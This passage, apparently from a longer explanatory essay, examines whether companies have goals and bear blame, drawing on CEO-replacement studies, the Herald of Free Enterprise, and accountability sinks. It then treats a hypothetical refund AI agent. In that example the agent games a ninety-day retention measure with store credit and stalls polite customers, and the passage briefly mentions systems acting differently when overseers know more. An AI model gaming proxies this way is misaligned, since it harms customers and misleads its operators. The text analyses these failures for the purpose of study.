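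The economist Dan Davies revived Beer's approach in *The Unaccountability Machine*. According to the *Project Syndicate* review, Davies argues that an organisation has to preserve itself as well as carry out its mission, so it needs people to do several jobs. His example is an Elton John cover band. The musicians do the work, the conductor coordinates them, the tour manager finds the resources, the artistic director looks ahead, and Elton John supplies the idea of what the band is for. A new conductor could take over without changing that idea.

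Davies is best known for writing about accountability sinks, arrangements that stop complaints from reaching anyone able to act on them. In an interview described in McCay's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, he also says that a system has no incentives because it is not conscious, but that it does have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". This description avoids the objection that a company cannot want anything because it has no feelings. Davies also claims less than List does, because something can respond consistently without having goals, as a knee does when tapped.

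Davies applies his view to Fox News, the American cable channel, and its dispute with Dominion, a maker of voting machines. On election night in 2020 Fox declared, correctly and before other news organisations, that Joe Biden had won Arizona. Fortune (2023) reports that the call infuriated Donald Trump's supporters and that internal emails mentioned the audience's anger. Five days after the election Rupert Murdoch, Fox's founder, told its chief executive that the channel was "getting creamed by CNN", and by Biden's inauguration it had dropped from first to third in the news ratings. Meanwhile, Fox broadcast accusations by Trump and his allies that Dominion had helped steal the election. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (2023) said that Fox, unlike the audience that provided its profits, did not believe the election had been stolen.

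Fox maintained that airing the accusations was part of its job as a news organization. In 2023 it paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle the case. According to The Daily Beast's *Dominion's Big Fox News Settlement Is America's Loss*, Fox also acknowledged court rulings that certain claims about Dominion were false.

The Fox case illustrates Davies's idea well but is weak evidence for it. Seen as a system, Fox responded to falling ratings much as a thermostat responds to a cold room. An accurate report drove viewers away, programmes that pleased them might bring them back, and nobody had to want the public to believe a falsehood. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that executives may have knowingly put the audience ahead of accuracy. They were reading and discussing the ratings, and they had the authority to keep the accusations off the air. Choosing between these explanations requires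 knowing whether different executives would have done the same. Even if they would have, the cause might be that viewers could switch to smaller right-wing channels such as Newsmax, rather than anything peculiar to Fox.

### When the chief executive changes

Economists have tried something like the replacement test on thousands of companies, although they have mostly looked at investment and debt, not misconduct. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms, for three years or more at each. Their sample contained about 600 firms and ran from 1969 to 1999. They treated each company policy, such as how much to borrow or pay out in dividends, as a sum:

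*policy = the firm's usual level + the effect of the year + the effect of current circumstances + the manager's effect + an unexplained remainder*

If a firm borrows more than usual while a certain manager is there, and her next firm does too, Bertrand and Schoar attribute some of the borrowing to her. Adding the managers' identities to their statistical model raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average, and by about eleven points for the number of acquisitions. Roughly half of the extra debt associated with a manager at one firm reappeared at the next. When they repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years early, the pattern almost vanished, which suggests that policies changed after managers arrived and not before.

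Bertrand and Schoar said they were estimating only whether firms' policies vary with who is in charge, not how much managers cause firms to change. Boards do not hire at random, and one that plans to buy up competitors will look for a manager who has done it before.

Not everything that managers leave unexplained can be credited to the firm. For capital spending, Bertrand and Schoar could explain 91 per cent of the variation before they added any managers, but that figure includes the effects of the year and of circumstances such as cash flow, as well as the firm's usual level of spending. That usual level reflects everything about the firm that stays the same, including its industry, machinery and location. A railway spends more on equipment than an advertising agency does, regardless of what anyone at either company prefers.

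The usual level can even reflect one person's preferences. If a founder runs her company for the whole period, we cannot separate her influence from the company's using these data, and her taste for debt will look like the company's. A firm effect therefore shows that something has lasted, but not that the firm has a preference.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, came closer to a proper replacement test by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to their firms' performance. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), which summarizes an earlier version, they examined 8,615 firms between 1990 and 2007 and used departures caused by death, poor health and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement. They found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability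 after these departures.

An average could hide a mixture of bold successors and cautious ones. In the published version, Fee and his colleagues therefore checked how widely policies varied, and found no unusual variation after these departures either. Policies changed sharply after other departures, such as those in which the board may have wanted a new direction. The changes were larger when the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and his colleagues infer that managers do have styles, and that boards consider those styles when hiring. They also found that managers did not carry their styles from one employer to another, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

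This is the best evidence that something other than the chief executive keeps a company on the same course. That something could be the board rather than a goal of the company's own, because the board usually stays when a chief executive dies and can appoint a successor who will carry on as before. Ruling out this explanation would require cases in which the board changed too.

*Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) also weakens the case that managers shape what companies do. Jarosiewicz and Ross tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar and got generally weaker results. They then made artificial data by assigning managers at random to firms where they had never worked, and the results were generally as strong as with the real data. A manager cannot have shaped the dividends of a company she never joined, so much of the apparent effect may come from the statistical method.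 This can happen, for example, because a company's borrowing often stays high or low for several years in a row, so any manager assigned to those years will seem to explain part of the pattern.

Jarosiewicz and Ross thought that managers' style might be too complex to detect in financial accounts, and they did not conclude that managers are interchangeable. A weaker manager effect also doesn't make the firm effect easier to interpret, because a flaw in measuring managers is not evidence about companies' goals.

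*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026), a more recent study of deaths, gives individuals a larger role. It covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. Fee and his colleagues had 109. As in the earlier study, sudden deaths made no significant difference to average profitability, but some firms did much better afterwards and others much worse. The typical change in return on assets, up or down, was 1.3 percentage points larger than at similar firms, which is a lot for companies with a median return of 6 per cent.

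Investors seemed to know which deaths would matter. In a tenth of cases the share price fell by at least 13 per cent around the announcement, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 per cent. Over the next two years, profitability tended to decline where the price had fallen most and improve where it had risen most.

Still, a new chief executive can improve a company's results without changing its aims. Jenter and colleagues found clearer changes in performance than in policies. After chief executives died suddenly, the only policies that varied significantly more than at similar firms were dividends, cash holdings and sales growth. These results show that many chief executives affect how well a company does, but they are weaker evidence about who sets its direction.

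The answer probably differs from company to company. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, offers a theory in which small differences in managers' expertise lead to very different conduct in complex environments, because managers concentrate on what they already know. In simpler environments, how they divide their attention reduces the differences.

The firms in all these studies replaced one person, or a few, and kept the board, the middle managers and the bonus scheme. The studies also measure things that owners may be happy with. A firm that carries the same level of debt for thirty years under five chief executives may have found the right level for its industry. Evidence of a goal that nobody chose would have to show conduct that the owners did not want and that continued after both the managers and the directors were replaced, and none of these studies provides it.

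### Bankers and coin tosses

An experimenter can also change whether people are thinking about their jobs, rather than replace the people in those jobs. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) did this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* with 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned half to answer seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and the other half to answer questions about everyday matters, such as how much television they watched.

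Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew in advance whether heads or tails would win. They received the money only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but a group of honest people should report wins on about half its tosses.

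The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported winning 51.6 per cent of the time, which is consistent with honesty, while those who had been thinking about work reported 58.2 per cent. If the second group lied only about losing tosses, they lied about roughly 16 per cent of them, since half of all tosses should lose and 16 per cent of that half is about 8 points. In an experiment with 133 employees from other industries, Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect of asking people about their work. They also found no significant difference among 222 students randomly assigned to answer questions about either banking or everyday topics.

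This design rules out the explanation that banks attract dishonest people, who would have cheated after the television questions too. The researchers concluded that the business culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty. According to a University of Zurich summary, 80 employees of other banks gave statistically similar results, but the finding should not be applied to the whole industry without a random sample of it.

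A later study elsewhere did not find this effect. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the task with 1,282 people on three continents, including 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Both groups of bankers showed some dishonesty, but thinking about work did not significantly increase it.

Some differences between the studies might explain this. The top prize was $140 instead of $200, and the new participants worked for commercial banks. In the Middle East, the researchers could not confirm that the work questions had made people think about banking. They checked by asking participants to complete word fragments, and many turned the one meant to produce "broker" into "cooker", a local word for a stove. The same kind of check succeeded in the much larger Asia-Pacific sample, but Rahwan and colleagues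 still found no significant effect there.

Selection is a harder problem. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many of the others worried about bad publicity, and the researchers suspect that only banks confident in their culture said yes. The later study therefore gives good reason to doubt that banking makes people dishonest everywhere, but it cannot show whether the bank in the earlier study had a bad culture.

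Even if the original result is right, it does not show that a bank has a goal. The employees who cheated did it for their own gain, and their bank gained nothing. At most, the experiment supports one step in the argument, that a role can change what the same person is willing to do. A tendency could then survive a change of staff, because each new recruit might behave well at home and badly at work.

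### Profit as a goal that no owner holds

Profit is the most familiar goal that people attribute to companies, and it seems to be the owners' goal. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that an executive should run the business as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that a company should serve its shareholders but deny that this always means making them as rich as possible. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would not want a company she owns shares in to do the same.

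Friedman could reply that the company should make the money and let the shareholder spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when making money and doing good are separable, as with gifts to charity, which she can make herself. But some harm is much easier to avoid than to undo. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who dislikes such sales may achieve less by donating her dividend to gun control than Walmart would by not selling the magazines.

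Suppose, in their model, that a company can earn 200 with a dirty method that does 120 of damage to outsiders, or 170 with a clean one. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight between 0, if she ignores it, and 1, if she counts it as fully as her own money. She votes for the clean method if her weight is greater than the lost profit divided by the damage (30/120, or a quarter). If every shareholder has a weight of 0.4, the dirty method is worth only 152 to them (200 minus 0.4 × 120), so they unanimously choose the clean one, whereas a board that maximises market value picks the dirty one because it earns 30 more.

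The board cannot detect its mistake from the share price. Hart and Zingales assume that people care about harm only when they feel responsible for it. A shareholder who had no say in choosing the dirty method will pay full price for the shares, so the company has a market value of 200 even if every owner would have voted against that method.

Takeovers can push a company the same way. Suppose the board chooses the clean method and a bidder who cares only about money offers 180 for the company. Each small shareholder can see that 180 is more than 170 and that her own decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome. If they all reason like this, the bidder gets the company and switches to the dirty method. Hart and Zingales credit the legal scholar Einer Elhauge with seeing that takeovers can drive companies towards profit against their own shareholders' interests. After a successful bid, the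 new owner at least wants this result, but the fear of a bid may lead a board to choose the dirty method even when no owner wants it.

Profit pursued against their other wishes would then be a goal that none of the owners holds, though all of them like money. One can reply that this is just poor aggregation of the owners' wishes. Nearly all shareholders want profit and a board can easily measure it, so the board uses it as a rough guide and leaves out their other wishes. On this view, the company has no goal of its own, and nobody has properly consulted its owners. Hart and Zingales seem to assume this too, since their remedy is a shareholder vote on company policy.

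The reply is persuasive if a vote would work, but it does not settle the matter by itself. The discursive dilemma is also a problem of aggregation, and Pettit uses it to argue that a group can have a mind of its own. The test is how the company behaves once its owners have made their wishes clear. If it adopts the clean method and sticks to it, poor aggregation was the only problem. If its targets and promotions still reward profit, and managers keep finding new ways to shift costs onto outsiders, the tendency is independent of the owners' wishes.

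A shareholder vote at Walmart might have provided a small test. Some shareholders, including Trinity Church in New York, proposed that the board oversee the sale of products that especially endanger public safety. Walmart left the proposal off the ballot. Trinity sued and won at first, but Walmart won on appeal in 2015, so the shareholders never voted on it.

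## Can a company be responsible when no person in it is?

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987), puts the death toll at 193.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official investigation, found fault with several of the crew. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was on the car deck shortly before departure but did not think closing the doors was part of his job. The chief officer left the deck without making sure anyone had closed them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company's orders let him assume the ship was ready unless someone told him otherwise.

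Sheen thought the main faults lay higher up. Another of the company's ferries had already sailed with its doors open, and captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore dismissed the idea. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) quotes the best-known verdict on the operator, Townsend Thoresen: "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness".

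The captain and the chief officer lost their licences for a time, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company and several individuals collapsed in 1990. The legal scholar Eric Colvin complained that the law required a liable individual to be found first, which kept courts from giving any weight to the company's sloppiness. List, who takes the example from Pettit, says the law in effect treated the deaths as bad luck or a natural disaster.

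The failed prosecution bears on liability, though, and does not settle how much moral blame the people at Townsend Thoresen deserved.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when something that cannot appropriately be blamed does harm that a person would be to blame for, and the people involved deserve no blame, or much less in total than the harm seems to call for.

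A lone ferryman who ignored several warnings and set off with his bow open would certainly be to blame for the deaths of his passengers. It is harder to find anyone at Townsend Thoresen who deserved as much blame. The assistant bosun overslept, which is a common lapse and usually harmless. The managers who refused the warning light never told a ship to sail with its doors open. They all deserved some blame, so any gap in responsibility was only partial. List makes the case cleaner by supposing, for the sake of argument, that no individual did anything wrong, but that was not true of the real ferry.

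There is also no gap if the company is a fit target for blame, because it can then bear the blame that its people do not. List agrees that companies must be responsible, but he rejects the argument that they must be because some terrible harms would otherwise be nobody's fault. Some harms may, unfortunately, be nobody's fault. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. It would be a mistake to look for a culprit there, and the crowd of strangers is itself too disorganised to be one.

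The philosopher Hein Duijf suggested a more careful version of the argument to List. If a theory of blame leaves gaps that seem wrong, the theory probably needs to change, but we could deny that the gaps are real, blame individuals more readily, or accept that companies can be responsible too. The last option needs independent support, which means saying what makes anything fit for blame and then checking whether companies have it.

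### What makes something fit for blame

List gives three conditions for being fit for blame, adapted from earlier work by Pettit. An agent must have goals and beliefs, and be able to judge its choices right or wrong and act on those judgments. It must have the information needed for those judgments, or reasonable access to it. It must also have freedom and control over its choices. A dog has goals but cannot judge whether stealing a sausage is right, so people don't blame it for doing so.

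A well-organised company could meet all three conditions. It might have a safety committee that reviews new routes and can veto them. It can usually learn how its actions will affect other people at least as well as any individual can. Freedom is the hardest condition to meet, and List divides it into two parts. The company must have been able to do otherwise, as when a board considers a safer plan and turns it down. Its own beliefs and goals must also make the difference to what it does, as a person's intention does when she raises her hand deliberately rather than by reflex.

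Townsend Thoresen knew about the doors from its captains, and it could have paid for a light. It is less clear whether the company could judge its own conduct. A company with no working procedure for weighing safety may fail List's first condition, in which case the sloppiest companies would be the hardest to blame. List proposes that a powerful organisation should get its charter or operating licence only after showing that its procedures make it fit to be held responsible. Under that rule, the ferry company could not have carried passengers without showing this. The rule might prevent similar gaps in responsibility, but it doesn't settle who is to blame in this case.

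Pettit's later, shorter argument, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, is that anything "conversable" is fit to be held responsible, and that corporations are conversable. Roughly, this means that others can reason with them and hold them to what they say. The argument suits a company that signs promises, answers complaints and defends its record in public. A critic will say that people do all the talking, so the dispute is again about whether a company's views can differ from those of its members.

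List does not require a company to have feelings to be responsible, and he thinks it very likely that companies have none. He concludes that companies have no rights of their own and should have legal rights only where those serve people or animals, but he sees no contradiction in blaming something that cannot suffer. Anyone who thinks blame is pointless unless its target can feel guilt will want to add the capacity for guilt as a condition, which no existing company would meet.

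### Why the shares may not add up

A company acts only through people, so if it deserves blame, one might expect to be able to divide all of the blame among them. List agrees that individuals can share responsibility for what a group agent does if they knowingly and voluntarily play one of three roles. Managers, officials and representatives *enact* its decisions. Directors, shareholders and sometimes regulators *authorise* them. Founders and policy makers *design* the organisation that makes them. On the ferry, the crew enacted the departure, the directors authorised the service, and whoever wrote the orders that let a captain assume his ship was ready helped design the organisation.

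Pettit (2007) argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that these shares can fall short because people have excuses that the company lacks. The captain could say that he did not know the doors were open, but the company could hardly say that it had no idea this might happen, since another of its ships had already sailed with open doors and its captains had written to it about an indicator light.

Voting creates a different difficulty. If a board of nine approves a dangerous plan by seven votes to two, each of the seven can truthfully say that the plan would have passed without her vote, since one changed vote would have made it six to three. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, nobody would be responsible for the plan.

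List uses this to show that the test is too simple. Under a better test, someone contributed to a result if their act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce it. Any five votes are enough to pass the plan, but four are not. Each of the seven supporters' votes is therefore a necessary part of some group of five, so all seven supporters contributed. The excuse "it would have happened anyway" therefore creates much less of a gap than it first seems to.

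A decision that nobody voted for, such as the pay sacrifice made by Pettit's three workers, is harder to deal with. If only those who vote for an outcome share responsibility for it, none of the workers is responsible. List makes the same point about a court but notes that one could reject the voting condition. The workers know how their procedure works, can see the result before they act on it and could vote again. A real gap in responsibility is more likely in a large company, because the specialists who each settle one part of a decision may never see the whole.

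List also compares a company's members to the parts of a person's body. Muscles and brain regions all contribute to what a person does, but if she steals something, nobody says that her cerebellum committed the theft. He argues that a company's act likewise belongs to the company, even though it could not have happened without the members. The analogy explains how an act can be the company's own, but it is less help with blame, because a manager, unlike a cerebellum, can usually refuse to take part.

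### The case against blaming companies

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has argued since the 1980s that corporations are not morally responsible for anything. He holds that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with a body he directly controls. A company has no body, and people do everything it is said to do. According to a student thesis by Jacobsen, Velasquez regards talk of a corporation as a metaphor for a group of people. David Rönnegard reaches a similar conclusion in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015).

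The requirement that an agent carry out the act with its own body looks too strict. A general who orders the shelling of a village is to blame even though other people fire the guns. Velasquez could reply that the general forms the intention in his own mind, while a company's members supply both the intention and the action. His objection then depends on whether group agents exist. Pettit's example of the three workers is a serious answer to it, but only for organisations that do reach views of their own.

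According to a different objection, a company could have every ability that List asks for and still not be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä make this objection about machines in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that responsibility depends on how someone came to have her values as well as on what she can do now. Suppose that brainwashers secretly replace a woman's values overnight with ones she cannot shed. She may now think exactly like someone who developed those values over a lifetime, but it seems unfair to blame her for acting on them. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is always in her position, because engineers gave it its values. They also argue that people and robots cannot together form a morally responsible collective.

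The same reasoning counts against holding ordinary companies responsible, because their founders and managers write their aims. It is weaker against a company whose goal emerged as its targets and routines drifted over decades, because nobody implanted that goal. But such drift is not much like growing up, since a person can look back on her upbringing and reject parts of it. A company would need some way of doing the same before the comparison supported holding it responsible.

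Other critics worry about the practical effects of blaming companies. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* attributes the weakness of the corporate social responsibility movement to the mistake of treating companies as moral agents, and suggests pursuing the movement's aims through politics instead. Many people also fear that blaming the company protects the individuals at fault. The directors may express the company's regret and the company may pay a fine, while the people who ignored warnings keep their jobs. Shareholders and workers who did nothing wrong may end up paying for the fine.

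Pettit replies that blaming the company does not reduce the blame its staff deserve. A manager who knowingly ignored a warning is just as guilty whether or not his employer is guilty too, and an investigator can pursue both. This is right in principle, but individuals may still escape blame in practice, because investigators have limited time and a company may be glad to settle if that ends the questions about its staff. The unfairness of fines is a reason to choose penalties carefully. List suggests restricting a company's operations as well as fining it, though restrictions can also cost innocent people their jobs.

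### Accountability sinks

When nobody seems to be to blame, it may be because nobody can find the person who is. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies describes accountability sinks, arrangements in which decisions are left to a complicated rule book or standard procedures, so that no one can trace a mistake to its source.

A Working Library, a website that discusses the book, gives the example of a hotel guest whose room is not ready because an executive cut the cleaning staff months earlier to improve the accounts. If he did this by setting a rule of one cleaner for every twenty rooms, nobody now decides each morning how many cleaners the hotel needs. The desk clerk cannot change the rule and can offer only a voucher. The guest can complain only to her, and the complaint goes no further, so the executive sees lower costs but doesn't hear about the queue in the lobby.

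Davies holds that a sink works only if it breaks this link, so that what happens to the people affected doesn't influence how the system runs. Under his "fundamental law of accountability", people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The clerk therefore has nothing to account for, however angry the guest is. The law is more plausible if it also covers what a person could have changed at the time, since a captain whose ship has sunk can no longer change anything but still has to explain himself.

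A sink and a responsibility gap can look the same to the guest, who finds nobody to blame in either case. But somebody at the hotel may well be to blame. If the executive knew that guests would be left waiting and did not care, he is responsible for the wait, and the sink only makes him hard to find. The ferry captains' requests for a warning light similarly went to managers who could have acted on them and who did not have to sail on the ships. A company can also have a gap without a sink. Its specialists might together approve a harmful product, honestly and carefully, and then withdraw it the day after the first complaint.

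The two problems therefore need different remedies. A hotel can deal with an accountability sink by giving its clerk the executive's telephone number, or the power to call in more cleaners. Neither would close a responsibility gap, where the complaint reaches someone who is not at fault.

### Machines that learn

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create gaps of the same kind. Champagne and Tonkens credit him with the term "responsibility gap" in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. With an ordinary machine, the maker knows the rules it follows and the operator can learn them from the manual, so one of them is to blame if it does harm while working as designed. A learning machine changes its rules in use, and eventually neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither has enough control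 to be fairly held responsible. In Porter's (2021) version of the general argument, people seem to lack both control and knowledge when an autonomous system causes a harm they did not foresee.

List's conditions suggest that unpredictability alone does not excuse a person who puts a machine to work, because they apply to her own choice to use it. A bank manager who lets a learning program approve loans may not know whom it will refuse, but she can know that it changes with use, that nobody has checked it for months and that a wrong refusal could ruin a family. That is enough to judge whether she should be using it. List's roles support the same conclusion, since she has knowingly authorised the program's decisions and somebody else has designed it. Robert Sparrow, who thinks that truly autonomous weapons would leave a gap in responsibility, accepts a similar point about weapons that are merely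 hard to predict. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire remains responsible for where the shells land.

This leaves the manager an excuse if she tested the program carefully, watched it closely and nobody could reasonably have expected the failure. Such cases may be rarer than they seem, and people have a motive to exaggerate them. Michael Robillard, writing about weapons on the Practical Ethics blog in 2017, warned that treating a machine's acts as separate from human decisions lets its designers and programmers stop asking whether they or their colleagues were at fault.

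For the cases that remain, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A bank could ask the same of a director before it switched on its loan program. Families wrongly refused a loan would then know whom to complain to. It is less clear that the director would deserve blame for an error she could not have prevented, but her signature would give her a strong reason to find out what the program was doing.

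## What changes when the delegate is an algorithm instead of an employee?

A retailer replaces the forty clerks who decide which customers get refunds with an AI agent that reads each complaint, checks the order, writes to the customer and pays the refund, under a standing instruction to "keep customers". The retailer still has a principal-agent problem, because it relies on a delegate whose work it cannot fully see. But employers developed most of their tools for that problem with people in mind.

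### An employer's tools

| Tool | With a clerk | With an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | References, an interview and a trial period | Improves, because the retailer can run thousands of test claims first |
| Pay | A bonus for good decisions | Lapses, so training has to do its work |
| Monitoring | A supervisor checks a sample | Produces fuller records, but they are harder to interpret |
| Threat of dismissal | Deters carelessness and theft | Lapses as a threat, though the retailer can switch the system off |
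| Professional norms | The clerk knows what colleagues would think shameful | Needs a substitute, such as firm limits on what the system can do |
| Loyalty | The clerk may care about the firm | Needs a substitute in how the developer builds the system |

Selection improves the most. Employers often have to judge applicants by indirect signs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the economist Michael Spence's explanation of why employers pay more for a degree even if it teaches nothing useful. Able people find a degree easier to get, so it sorts them from the rest. The retailer can test an algorithm directly, by running it on ten thousand old claims and comparing its answers with those of its best clerks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that it may still be hard to know in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised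 business task. Testing on old claims also gives little indication of how the algorithm will handle new kinds of complaint.

Pay no longer works as an incentive because "robots don't necessarily care about money", as Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it in a remark Kolt quotes. Engineers might build a system that did care about money, but it would then have the conflict of interest that the law on delegates tries to solve. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong fault. Unlike a clerk who approves a friend's false claim from a bad motive, a system that misinforms a customer about an unusual order lacks competence, which a bonus would not fix.

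The threat of dismissal fails for the same reason as pay. The retailer can switch the system off, but that prospect does not make the system careful. A retailer that has let its clerks go may also find it too expensive to switch the system off.

Monitoring gets better in some ways and worse in others. An AI agent can automatically record everything it does, which no clerk could. Close supervision is also less likely to discourage it. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a delegate who expects a well-informed boss to overrule him has less reason to gather information. A simple refund system should not have this problem, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a more strategic system might behave differently depending on what its overseers know.

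Making sense of the records is harder, because AI agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Researchers are therefore exploring ways to monitor AI systems with other AI systems. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, since the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and a failure would spread further if people had come to rely on them.

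Forty clerks also make different mistakes. If one of them misreads the rule on worn shoes, about one shoe claim in forty goes wrong. The AI agent would get every shoe claim wrong if it misread the rule, although a single correction would fix them all.

### Information that nobody has

A mechanic can sell a motorist brake pads she does not need because he knows more about cars than she does. Economists call this asymmetric information. Dowding and Taylor (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* that the problem differs when the delegate is a machine, because the missing information may not be known to anyone.

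Dowding and Taylor start from Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are opaque. A company may keep its algorithm secret, or outsiders may lack the training to understand it. An auditor with access and expertise can overcome both obstacles. But a system that learns from data may operate on such a large scale, and use such unfamiliar patterns, that even its designers cannot follow it. Dowding and Taylor cite a 2023 estimate that ChatGPT performed about 175 billion calculations to choose its next word. An engineer could in principle check them all, but only by repeating the computation.

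A system can therefore serve someone well for reasons she would not recognise. In one of Dowding and Taylor's examples, a man believes he picks films because they are exciting, but pictures of flames, smoke and damaged buildings predict his choices better. The recommendations suit him as long as the films with flames are also the exciting ones, which may no longer be true when the system moves on to a new range of films. A refund system might similarly learn that honest customers attach photographs, which would work until dishonest customers started attaching them too. Dowding and Taylor compare this divergence to an employee's shirking, but without the selfishness.

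The retailer could choose a simpler system that people can understand, but simpler systems are sometimes less accurate. It could also let a clerk overrule the AI agent, though the studies that Dowding and Taylor cite on human involvement had mixed results. Combining doctors' judgments with a machine's assessed images of suspected skin cancer better than either did alone, but letting people overrule a machine made lie detection less accurate.

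Dowding and Taylor conclude that people need a way to evaluate an algorithm more than they need an explanation of it. They borrow a method from discrimination research. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers identical fictional CVs under different names, and the applicants with stereotypically white names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. An auditor could likewise send the refund system pairs of claims that differ in one detail. The auditor would not need access to the system's workings, but would have to think of the right detail to vary. Testing only names and postcodes, for example, would not reveal that the system was relying on photographs.

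### Three steps at which delegation fails

Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) divides delegation into three steps. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the delegate, and have the delegate turn it into the right actions. The refund system could fail at any step.

The retailer says it wants to keep customers, but it wants to keep them at a profit. Suppose the clerks used to refuse 200 claims a month, averaging 40 each, and 60 of those customers never came back. The AI agent pays every claim and keeps all 60. If each is worth 50 in future profit, the retailer has spent an extra 8,000 to gain 3,000. The agent did exactly what the retailer asked, but the request didn't mention profit.

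Once the managers know that they want customers who are satisfied enough to keep buying, they still have to convey that goal to the system. Their engineers need something a computer can measure, so they count a customer as kept if her account is still open after ninety days. People with unspent store credit rarely close their accounts, so the system starts offering credit to customers who are entitled to cash. Korinek and Balwit give an everyday example in which Tim, on his way out to a party at 11 p.m., tells his phone to "call Jon". He means his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls his boss and wakes him up.

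Even with the right goal and a good measure, the system has to learn which claims to believe. The retailer trains it on past decisions by clerks who were suspicious of certain neighbourhoods. The retailer removes addresses from the records, but the system picks up the same pattern from delivery depots and keeps refusing honest people. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar failure in a program that screens job applicants. Its developer leaves out race, but the program infers it from names, addresses and colleges.

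Depending on the failure, the managers have to reconsider their aim, the engineers have to reconsider their measure, or both have to reconsider the training data. Korinek and Balwit admit that the steps overlap in practice, and a retailer that sees only a rise in complaints may not know where to start.

### Serving the retailer and serving everyone else

Suppose the system learns that customers who threaten to leave often do, while those who ask politely usually stay, so it pays those who threaten and stalls those who are polite. If this appals the managers, the system has failed to serve its operator, which Korinek and Balwit call a failure of direct alignment. If the managers look at the figures and leave it running, the system serves its operator at the expense of the polite customers. That is a failure of social alignment, which considers the welfare of everyone the system affects.

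Social alignment requires some agreement about what society wants. Korinek and Balwit accept that people often disagree, so they ask a system to respect only the preferences that people generally share. Most people would agree that paying valid claims is better than stalling them. They might disagree about whether long-standing customers should get faster service, so the retailer could decide that. Winning customers from a rival would not count against the system either, because society accepts fair competition.

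Clerks, like algorithms, can serve an employer at its customers' expense. But if a manager ordered forty clerks to stall polite customers, some might object, resign or talk to a newspaper. A retailer that automates the work loses that check, unless the developer has trained the system to refuse such orders.

### Why no instruction covers every case

A longer instruction would prevent some of these failures, but preventing all of them would take what economists call a complete contract, an agreement that settles what happens in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which seems complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

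Contracts have gaps because people cannot think of everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify every fact. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar gaps in reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that a complete contract with an AI system would have to specify the right action and its reward for every possible input and output, and that designers would still struggle to translate complex human values into a score. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) observes, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that investors can write some rules for a company but, like AI programmers, cannot provide for every situation.

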